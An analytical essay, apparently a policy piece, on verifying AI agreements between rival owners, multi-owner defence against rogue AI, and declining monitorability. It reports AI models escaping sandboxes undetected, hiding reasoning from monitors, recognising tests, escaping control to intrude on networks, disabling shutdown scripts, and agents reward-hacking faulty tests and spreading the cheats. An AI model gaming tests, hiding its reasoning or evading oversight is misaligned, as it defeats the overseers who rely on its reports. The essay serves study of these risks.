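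Copying can also help the side that is behind. A rival that steals the model may catch up in days, which raises d for any government with good spies. But theft takes time to organise, the thief needs enough chips to run the model, and a stolen model is no help against an attack already under way. A defender AI that already exists may go from restrained to armed in the few minutes it takes to change its permissions. Monthly inspections would be nearly useless against such a fast change, which is the main argument for shared locks or continuous monitoring.

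### Inspection that helps an attacker

Arms control is rare, even though both sides in an arms race could save money by agreeing to stay at the same relative strength with fewer weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that the main obstacle is monitoring, because whatever proves that a state is complying may also endanger its security. When no arrangement avoids this problem, the states arm. The main version of their model lets only one side arm, but they show in an appendix that the results hold when both can.

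Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of their cases. Inspectors looking for banned weapons wanted access to the sites of Saddam Hussein's security services, where he might have hidden them. The same access could show a hostile government how Saddam protected himself and where to bomb. If Iraq refused, the inspectors could not easily tell whether he had weapons or was afraid of being killed.

To see the trade-off in the two-owner game, suppose that satellites alone give d = 0.5 and expose nothing that matters, so the trust needed is 0.40. Full inspection raises d to 0.9, but it also reveals so much about each side's weaknesses that mutual restraint is worth 2.3 instead of 4. An owner that shows restraint while its rival cheats now loses only 0.2 on average. But an owner that cheats against a restrained rival also loses only 0.2, because it gets 2.1 instead of 2.3. The trust needed rises to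 0.50. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how inspection can make owners more inclined to arm even though it improves detection.

Katzke and Futerman accept that this trade-off will probably defeat arms control for AI in general, but they think superintelligence is an exception. In their view, a project to build it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and would stand apart from the rest of the economy until it succeeded. States could keep the training site away from the computers that run their military AI, so an inspector would learn little about anything else. Because a race would be so dangerous, states should also be willing to reveal some secrets.

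They add that verification need not be perfect, because in a trust dilemma a state cheats only if it thinks the other side is cheating. Verification might mainly serve to create some initial trust, which would grow as each side saw the other keep the agreement. The payoffs they chose make this easy, because they require little trust even without verification. If d is the chance of catching a cheat, adding detection to their example lowers the trust needed from one ninth to (1 − d)/9, so an even chance brings it from 11 per cent to under 6.

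Verification matters more to a government that thinks winning the race would be almost as good as avoiding it. If racing alone is worth 9 instead of Katzke and Futerman's 2, with mutual restraint still at 10, the trust needed without verification is 50 per cent. An even chance of detection lowers it to 9 per cent, because a racer would then win only half the time. Their case for imperfect verification is therefore stronger for governments that reject their view of the stakes.

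Their claim that a superintelligence project would stand out has held up less well, because companies now train large models for ordinary commercial use and those models also speed up AI research. A satellite photograph of a large data centre is therefore no longer good evidence of such a project. Katzke and Futerman themselves warned that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with much less compute.

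That argument doesn't extend to defender AIs either. Inspectors can check an agreement not to build something by confirming that it is absent, but a defender has to operate in power grids, banks and government networks, where an inspector would see much else as well. An agreement to stop short of superintelligence could hold while rivals continued to fear each other's existing systems.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

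METR's November assessment shows how checking conflicts with secrecy. According to METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave it data on training methods and on the compute devoted to each area, the scores of unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR kept the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed information.

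METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Some of this material was hard to describe without revealing it. Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the material removed. A rival would particularly want to read that analysis because it bears on whether the acceleration will continue. A competitor could also use it to decide which of its own bottlenecks to fix.

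Secrecy was much less of a problem earlier in the year, when METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it points out, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. This is probably because a company can describe how it monitors its agents without teaching competitors to train better ones, whereas it would find it hard to explain why its research has sped up without helping competitors speed up theirs.

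That difference helps the optimists' case, because owners may be able to show each other that their systems are under control well before they can show how fast they are advancing. Showing control matters for preventing rogue AI, but a rival that fears falling behind wants to know how fast the others are advancing.

Outside evaluators with access can also add to an owner's account of its systems. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator willing to publish that disagreement is more useful to a worried rival than one that only endorses what the company writes.

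One way to avoid the trade-off is to let an evaluator see everything but publish only its conclusions. The rival then has to trust the evaluator's honesty, and also its judgement, since METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. An American competitor might accept METR's word, but a Chinese official has less reason to rely on an American non-profit and can't subpoena Anthropic, which Mowshowitz urges Congress to do. A joint team of American and Chinese evaluators might satisfy both governments, though each would suspect the other's members of spying.

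The case illustrates Coe and Vaynman's mechanism but does not test it. Anthropic had volunteered for the assessment and was protecting a commercial lead. A government that feared an attack would probably remove more.

### Proposals and prototypes

Designers of verification systems have to assume that cheats will be rich and determined. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider states that spend billions of dollars on AI projects and perhaps billions more on fooling inspectors. They want verification and enforcement to make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, so that a three-month run would take more than 25 years.

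That standard is sensible because it does not require anyone to catch every cheat. Inspectors have far longer to find a cheat whose project has been greatly slowed. But better methods would shorten the delay. If researchers cut the compute needed for a given result by two thirds every year, a hundredfold delay would disappear in a little over four years, so the limits would have to tighten continually.

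*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, focuses on how to combine methods so that each covers the others' weak points. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One layer consists of security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. Much of this technology either does not exist yet or is untested against a serious opponent.

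Layers of verification are powerful if they are independent. Six layers that each had only a 30 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time would together have an 88 per cent chance, enough to bring the trust needed in the basic game down to 0.11. But a government that hides a data centre and disables the chips' security features escapes all three hardware layers at once. The other three would have a 66 per cent chance of catching it in time, and the trust needed would rise to 0.29. A country that imprisons whistleblowers might escape that layer as well, and verification would then depend mostly on satellites and records of chip sales.

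The owner of an AI model can use cryptography to prove a fact about the model without revealing it. In November 2026 Anthropic and several academic partners published FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. The owner first publishes a commitment, which identifies the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without disclosing them. The owner can then attach a proof to any reply, and anyone can check the proof against the commitment. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

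After inspectors test a version of a defender AI, its owner could later use FlashProve to prove to them that the same version was still answering. If the owner retrained the system to attack, the new version would not match the tested version's fingerprint. The proof reveals nothing about the weights, so there is little trade-off between transparency and security on the one question of whether the version has changed.

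Proving that a reply came from a particular model still takes a lot of chip time. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that producing proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters took about 72 times as much chip time as running it normally, and about 94 times under the heaviest load. Checking a proof took about 17 seconds. No owner would prove every reply, but an inspector could pick replies at random from a complete log. Proving one in a thousand would add about 7 per cent to the owner's chip time. An owner that used a different model for 1,000 replies would have a 63 per cent chance of being caught, rising to more than 99 per cent for 5,000 replies.

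This works only if the log is complete. FlashProve shows which model wrote a reply, but not whether another model is running in another building or what the owner did with the reply.

A rival does not have to take Anthropic's word that the method works, because the code is public and the team has proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Pogorelec says the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The program that produces the proofs, called the prover, has not been formally proved correct. This lack of proof should worry the owner under inspection more than the inspector, because a faulty prover could leak secrets, but a sound verifier would still reject a false proof.

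Taken together, the methods cover compute and the identity of a model much better than they cover its use.

| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | Large new data centres | What the chips are doing, and small or scattered sites |
| Security features and monitors on chips | Large forbidden training runs on declared chips | Undeclared chips, and models that already exist |
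| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Secret projects and secret orders | Projects with few or very loyal staff |
| FlashProve | A switch to a different or retrained model in logged replies | Replies outside the log, and the purpose of any reply |
| Assessment by an outside evaluator | Hidden capabilities and the pace of research | Whatever the owner withholds or changes after the visit |

A rival can get direct warning of an order to attack only from people who know about it. In the past, a government preparing for war had to tell thousands of officers and engineers, any of whom might talk. An owner that can give the order to a few AI systems needs to tell far fewer people, so this source of warning may disappear as the systems improve.

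### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

Any check on an AI system's behaviour also depends on the system's monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines this as how far one can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The usual way to monitor an agent is to have a second AI system review the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works.

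On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties this method relies on were weakening. The institute had predicted this in May, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

Models need to write down less of their reasoning than they used to. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested before it had got beyond problems of about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

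In another test, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 per cent of its runs across all sandboxes. If it refused as often in the weakest sandbox, about one run in six there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

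AISI was testing whether a model can evade people who want to supervise it. A foreign inspector has a harder task, because the owner may be helping the model hide. An owner could instruct a defender AI to leave every mention of a planned attack out of its written reasoning, and an aligned system would do its best to comply. The owner would then be deceiving the inspector with the same skill that AISI measured when it gave models plain instructions.

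A staged order to attack would not prove that a defender AI would refuse a real one either. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated. If an inspector orders a defender AI to break into a foreign power station and it refuses, the refusal might be genuine, or the system might have recognised the test and given the response its owner wanted the inspector to see. Inspectors could make the test more realistic, but the most realistic version would be an order to attack a real power station, which no owner could safely allow.

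Chips can still be monitored as models improve, because a cleverer model doesn't make a data centre use less electricity. Rivals will therefore probably have to rely more on limits to compute and on locks outside the system, and less on reading a model's reasoning or asking what it would do. The compute limits would have to be tight enough to constrain an attack that used every permitted chip, but loose enough to leave each owner with a defender that could stop a rogue AI.

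## How the number of rival owners affects joint defence

The security dilemma depends on the number of rival owners, whereas optimists usually count AI systems. If one government controls a thousand aligned systems, it can immediately use them all against a rogue AI because it has no rival owner to fear. But the systems don't restrain that government, since they all do what it intends. If the systems are divided among ten owners, the other nine might resist any owner that misuses its systems, but each owner also has to worry about the other nine.

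The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity would be safer with many superintelligences than with one. In their model, the leading system can disable all the others if it needs less time to prepare an attack than the runner-up needs to catch up and prepare a defence. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 20. If the runner-up is 15 days behind, its defence is ready on day 35, five days after the attack. If it is 5 days behind, its defence is ready on day 25, before the attack. More developers usually means shorter gaps between them, which makes it harder for any one owner, or its escaped AI, to take over. In the race model, though, adding teams usually raised the chance of disaster, and each new owner is also another possible enemy.

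### When one armed rival is enough

In the two-owner game, an owner should show restraint only if its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. With n owners, suppose that a single armed rival is enough to leave a restrained owner at 0. The owner then needs all n − 1 of its rivals to hold back. If each does so with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that they all do is p^(n−1). The two-thirds rule now applies to that chance:

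p^(n−1) ≥ 2/3, which means p ≥ (2/3)^(1/(n−1)).

An owner with four rivals therefore has to be 90 per cent sure that each one will hold back from arming. If it is only 80 per cent sure of each, which would be enough with a single rival, the chance that all four hold back is 41 per cent, so it arms. If everyone knows that one owner in ten seeks dominance, five well-meaning owners will all arm.

Real owners, however, do not decide independently. Companies answer to their governments, and allies often act together. If ten owners belong to two blocs that each arm or hold back as a whole, the threshold is 67 per cent, the same as for two owners. Weaker links lower the threshold less. If there is an even chance that an owner's four rivals will act as one, and they otherwise decide separately, the trust needed in each falls from 90 to 84 per cent. But whatever makes rivals act together, such as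 a crisis over Taiwan, may also make all of them more likely to arm.

It may also take more than one armed rival to overpower a restrained owner. Optimists could argue that the owners who hold back will protect one another. Suppose they can hold off one armed owner but not two, so that restraint is still worth 4 unless at least two rivals arm. The expected value of restraint is then 4 multiplied by the chance that at most one rival arms, while arming is still worth 3 if no rival arms and 2 otherwise. The table compares the two cases.

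| Owners | Trust needed in each rival if one armed rival is enough | Trust needed if the others can hold off one armed rival | Pairs of owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 (there are no others) | 1 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 45 |

A third owner can make restraint much harder or much easier, depending on whether it can protect a victim. Protecting a victim is difficult for owners who have shown restraint, because they have built nothing they could use against the aggressor. They could still share patches, lend spare computing power and stop selling chips to the aggressor. These measures might defeat a slow attack, but probably not a sudden one.

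The last column of the table gives the number of pairs, n(n−1)/2. If owners inspect one another directly, each pair needs its own arrangement and can misread an accident as an attack. If each pair has a 2 per cent chance of such a scare each year, the yearly chance of at least one is 2 per cent with two owners, 18 per cent with five and 60 per cent with ten. However, cheating is more likely to be detected when more owners are watching. With ten owners, a single international inspectorate would need ten relationships instead of 45, but all ten owners would have to trust it.

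### Two powers or many

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether a world with many great powers is more peaceful than a world with two. Deutsch and Singer, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), argued that wars should become rarer and less intense as the number of powers grows. Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War* (1984), summarises their two reasons. With many powers, an enemy on one issue is often an ally on another, so implacable hatreds are less likely to form. Each power also has to divide its attention among more rivals, which makes it less likely to enter an arms race with any one of them.

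The argument about attention works only if owners divide their attention among their rivals. An arms race between two owners dies out if each answers the other's additions with half as much. But if each of five owners reacts this strongly to each of its four rivals, a round in which everyone adds one unit leads to a round in which everyone adds two, and the race never ends. If each owner instead divides the same reaction among its four rivals, it adds an eighth of a unit for each, or half a unit in total, and the race dies out.

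AI owners could fall into either pattern. A system that finds flaws in software works against every rival that runs the software, and a well-secured network keeps them all out, whereas an army that guards one border cannot guard another. An owner that expects to face its rivals one at a time therefore only has to keep up with the strongest, but one that fears they will combine has to keep up with all of them together.

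Kenneth Waltz, the best-known advocate of the opposite view, replied that divided attention leads to miscalculation. He thought that two superpowers could deter each other and also restrain their own reckless allies, as the United States did in 1956 when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal. The American government already has some of this control over its AI companies, as it showed in June 2026 by making Anthropic suspend foreign access to its newest models. If Washington and Beijing could each stop their companies from acting recklessly, any agreement would have only two parties.

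Wayman thought both sides were partly right because they meant different things by a world of two powers. Power may be concentrated in two states, or states may have split into two hostile camps, and one can happen without the other. Using data on wars between 1816 and 1965, Wayman found that wars were smaller when two states held most of the power. Wars were more common when states had formed two tight camps, but only in the twentieth century. These are correlations from a small number of major wars, and they concern fighting between states, not cooperation against a common enemy.

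If the findings carry over, the best arrangement is two strong owners with many ties between the two sides, and the worst is several equal owners in two hostile alliances. In 2026 the power to build the best models is concentrated in two countries. Whether two tight camps will form is still uncertain. South Korean companies and German banks were not part of Project Glasswing at first, and American export controls pushed some Asian customers towards local alternatives, so even America's allies have reasons not to rely completely on the United States.

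### Waiting for someone else to act

A rogue AI that threatens everyone creates a different problem, because each owner may hope that the others will deal with it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When everyone in a group benefits from something whether or not they help provide it, each member has a reason to leave that to others, and large groups tend to end up with too little of it.

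Suppose each unit of defence against a rogue costs the owner who provides it 1 and prevents damage worth 3, spread evenly over all owners. With two owners, each gets back 1.5 per unit it provides, so both contribute. With five, each gets back only 0.6, so none does. Olson noted that a member with a large enough stake may pay for everything while the small ones contribute nothing. If one of the five owners has half of what the rogue could damage, it gets back 1.5 per unit and provides the defence alone. The United States might be that owner, but its rivals would then face a very strong American defender that they had not helped to build or limit.

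If the rogue could kill everyone, adding owners would no longer shrink each owner's stake, since each would want to survive just as much, but they could still wait too long. If any one owner could stop the rogue by giving up a tenth of what survival is worth to it, and the owners could not agree on who should act, they would face what game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. In its symmetrical solution, where each owner is equally willing to act or wait, the chance that nobody acts is 1 per cent with two owners, 6 per cent with five and 8 per cent with ten. An agreed rota would remove this risk, and it would be far easier to write before an emergency than during one.

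AI companies have described their own position in similar terms. According to *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026), the leaders of the largest ones said in September 2026 that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. McKee compared fifty older mechanisms of control and is more hopeful, because almost all of them began with a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. This is a useful answer to the claim that nobody can start alone. But a list of mechanisms that lasted probably leaves out many rules that nobody else copied, and an owner that slows down by itself may lose a lot before others follow.

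Waltz saw two opposite ways that several powers can fail to stop an aggressor. They may pass the buck, leaving the fighting to others, or chain themselves to a reckless ally and follow it into a war. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) argues that which failure to expect depends on Jervis's offence-defence balance, as leaders perceive it. When attack seems to have the advantage, an ally may fall within weeks, so its partners rush to help it, whatever the quarrel was about. When defence seems stronger, they think they can safely wait while the aggressor wears itself out.

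Europe saw chain-ganging in 1914 and buck-passing in the 1930s. In 1914 most governments expected quick victories and joined the war almost at once. By 1938 they remembered the trenches and expected a slow war, so Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that somebody else would stop Hitler. Christensen and Snyder point out that both generations believed nearly the opposite of the truth about the weapons of their day. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) argues that the theory of chain-ganging is flawed and that the First World War was not a case of it, but the theory of buck-passing does not depend on that example.

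A defensive advantage calms rival AI owners and makes a rogue AI easier to contain, but it also tempts each owner to protect only itself and leave the rogue to the others. Waiting is an especially bad idea in this case. Hitler's opponents had some reason to think that a long war would weaken Germany, whereas a rogue AI that is taking over badly defended computers gets stronger every day.

If attack has the advantage, the danger is more like that of 1914. A South Korean defender AI might chase a rogue into a Chinese data centre and disable part of the power supply. If China retaliated and the United States felt it had to back South Korea, its ally, the rogue would have started a war between the owners without doing anything to provoke one. Christensen and Snyder thought that neither failure should occur when there are only two powers, because neither power depends on its allies for survival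 or has anyone else to leave the work to. This is a good argument for having few owners, but it assumes that both see the same threat. Two owners who expected the rogue to attack only one of them could still disagree about whose problem it was.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio has proposed a way to build defender AIs without leaving them to rival owners. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, a 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, he called for several highly secure, decentralised laboratories to work on defences against rogue AI. Multilateral oversight of the laboratories is meant to reduce the risk of an arms race between governments or companies.

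A shared network would help with both problems. Governments could pay for it through fixed contributions, which leaves less room for free-riding, and they would have to trust one institution instead of every other owner. Having several laboratories also makes it harder for one government to seize the whole defence. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of falling under its host government's control. The chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. But if any use of force needs the agreement of three laboratories, a hostile government or group of governments would have to control three, and the chance that at least three do fall is under 1 per cent.

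But such a network, like davidad's coalition of AI systems, could threaten any owner, and governments that feared one another would argue about who directed it, where the laboratories were and who saw the results first. Each member would also be tempted to keep a private defender in case the network failed. The voting rule would slow the network down, since three laboratories take longer to agree than one takes to act. Still, the network is the most complete answer so far to the problem of many owners, and owners could start with the parts that alarm nobody, such as patches and detection methods.

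### Whether a common threat unites rivals

Rivals can still work together when something threatens them both, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did against Hitler. The political scientist Stephen Walt gave this idea its best-known form in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), arguing that states join forces against the greatest threat, which need not be the strongest power. In his account, a state seems more threatening if it has more resources, is closer, is better able to attack and has more aggressive intentions.

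By these tests, a rogue AI will often look less dangerous than a rival owner, at least at first.

| Source of threat | A rogue AI soon after its escape | A rival owner |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Few, though they may grow quickly | Large data centres, an economy, perhaps an army |
| Closeness | Can reach any connected network | Its AI systems can do the same |
| Ability to attack | Unclear until it attacks | Partly known from tests and past operations |
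| Aggressive intentions | Unknown, and possibly hidden | Suspected after decades of disputes |

Owners who follow Walt's logic will therefore guard against each other until the rogue has grown and is much harder to stop. In the earlier illustration with invented numbers, five owners who could redirect three fifths of their arms had an effective defence of 57.6 units and needed a lead of four to one, so they could stop a rogue with up to 14.4 units. If the rogue starts with 10 units and doubles its resources every week, the owners have less than four days to agree.

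The wartime alliance also formed late. In April 1941 Churchill sent Stalin a warning about German troop movements, but Stalin suspected the British of trying to draw him into their war. He joined them only after Germany invaded in June. The Soviet Union was large enough to survive his mistake, but an owner that ignored a rival's warning about a fast-spreading AI might not survive.

There is some good evidence that both sides already see the danger. On 14 September 2026 China published a new version of its guidance on AI safety, National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and mentions reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers and broke into real systems outside their tests. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the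 risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the official concern back to 2024, when an earlier version of the guidance said that AI might copy itself and seek power. In July, Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control".

The same framework also lists foreign export controls as a danger to China's supply of chips and software, and says that uneven progress in AI is upsetting the balance of security in cyberspace. So its drafters worried about both rogue systems and rival owners. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the Chinese legal scholar Wen Yuheng says the guidance is not binding, although regulators may use it as a benchmark. Wen rightly adds that major countries need to build mutual trust, but that leaves open who should go first. Headlines in The Straits Times that month described a Chinese state newspaper attacking Anthropic's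 calls for a slowdown as a "Cold War" tactic, and Donald Trump dismissing warnings of doom to protect America's lead.

Britain wants to turn the shared concern into an agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would have four guardrails: people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents quickly, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public while staying out of the hands of bad actors.

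Fast incident reports would deal with one of the worst effects of rivalry, which is that owners keep quiet about systems they have lost. The G20 is a sensible forum because both the United States and China belong to it. But the guardrails mostly concern how each developer runs its own systems. They do not settle who may pursue a rogue system across a border, whose defenders should do it or how much each country should contribute. Governments can also agree that they need a common defence and still compete to lead it. China's framework, for example, would coordinate through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

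One case of defence across the rivalry has already happened without a treaty. In July, agents that had escaped from OpenAI's control broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Its staff studied the intrusion with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful for the job. This supports LeCun's case for openness more than the case for an alliance. Since anyone can download the model, Hugging Face did not have to ask China for help or let a foreign defender into its network.

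### A rogue that is hard to identify or hurts one owner first

Owners can unite against a rogue AI only if they recognise it. Görgen (2026) recounts in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI failed to notice in mid-2026 when its agents reached websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do. If the company that built an agent can miss its escape, a foreign government has little chance of knowing whose agent it is or whether anyone is directing it.

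The victim of an intrusion by a rogue AI will probably suspect a rival. Suppose a bank in Shanghai finds an unknown AI agent in its network. Chinese investigators believe that one in ten such intrusions is the work of a rogue AI and that foreign spies are behind the rest. They then find evidence that is four times as likely if the agent is rogue. Even so, the chance that it is rogue is only 31 per cent, so they would be right to think that spies were more likely. Investigators could also mistake spying for the work of a rogue AI, because a government caught spying could claim that its system had escaped.

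A rogue AI can divide rival owners further by attacking one of them first. If it disrupts American banks and power companies, the Chinese government may fear that it will spread but also welcome a weaker rival. Suppose China would use up resources worth 1 unit by helping and forgo an advantage worth another 1, but would lose 10 if it were attacked itself. China would then gain from helping only if its help prevented an attack that was otherwise more than 20 per cent likely. A rogue capable of planning could make an attack seem less likely than that by leaving Chinese networks alone until it was ready. Hitler also moved against his neighbours one at a time, so each could hope to be spared.

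A government might help anyway, to learn about the rogue system or to earn a favour. The most useful preparation would be for owners to promise, before anyone knows who the first victim will be, to deal with any escaped system together. Each owner has some reason to sign while it might be the one that needs help.

### Whether many systems are independent checks

Having many AI systems is a weaker safeguard if they tend to fail together. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with humanity's values, and so of being an ally. With fifty systems, the chance of at least one ally is more than 99 per cent, but only if each system's alignment is independent. If all fifty come from the same flawed training method, they may all turn out the same way, which would bring the chance back down to 10 per cent.

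Experiments from November 2026 show that systems which behave well alone can also misbehave together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. The agents had instructions not to cheat, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if, for example, its program recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

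Agents that worked alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. When Vaid put them in teams that could read one another's earlier work, 94 per cent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the shared record was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced this mostly to a sentence in the instructions stating that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests.

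Catching the cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat copied it. Warnings from honest teammates worked well only if they came early. In one experiment, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82 per cent after the same warning about a cheat that the system had accepted.

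Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent of agents within three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, 12 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds. The habit did not always last, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

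These results do not show that AI systems will join a rebellion. Copying a trick to pass a broken test is very different from plotting against an owner, and the trick was useful because honest work could not pass. Most of the agents, about 16,000, also ran on a single OpenAI model, and all of them did the same kind of task. The reviewer ran on the same model as the agents that cheated, but it caught nearly every cheat when its job was to check, which gives some support to Barak's hope that AI systems can monitor one another.

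The experiments show that adding agents does not necessarily add checks. Suppose each of five monitors misses a rogue's action one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it about once in 3,000 times. But if a shared weakness makes all of them fail together one time in twenty, they will all miss it at least that often, however many monitors the owner adds.

Different models check one another better than copies of the same model do. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Rival owners help because they train their systems separately and seldom let one another's agents read their work. These systems are less independent than they appear if companies train them on each other's outputs, as American officials say Moonshot did with Anthropic's.

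A joint defence would remove some of this separation. To catch a rogue quickly, the owners' defender AIs would have to share what they found and build on one another's work, like the teams in Vaid's experiments. If one defender broke into a network without permission and the shared record listed the operation as a success, the others might copy it. The owners could exchange warnings at once but share methods only after people from more than one owner had approved them, which would be safer but would slow the defence down.
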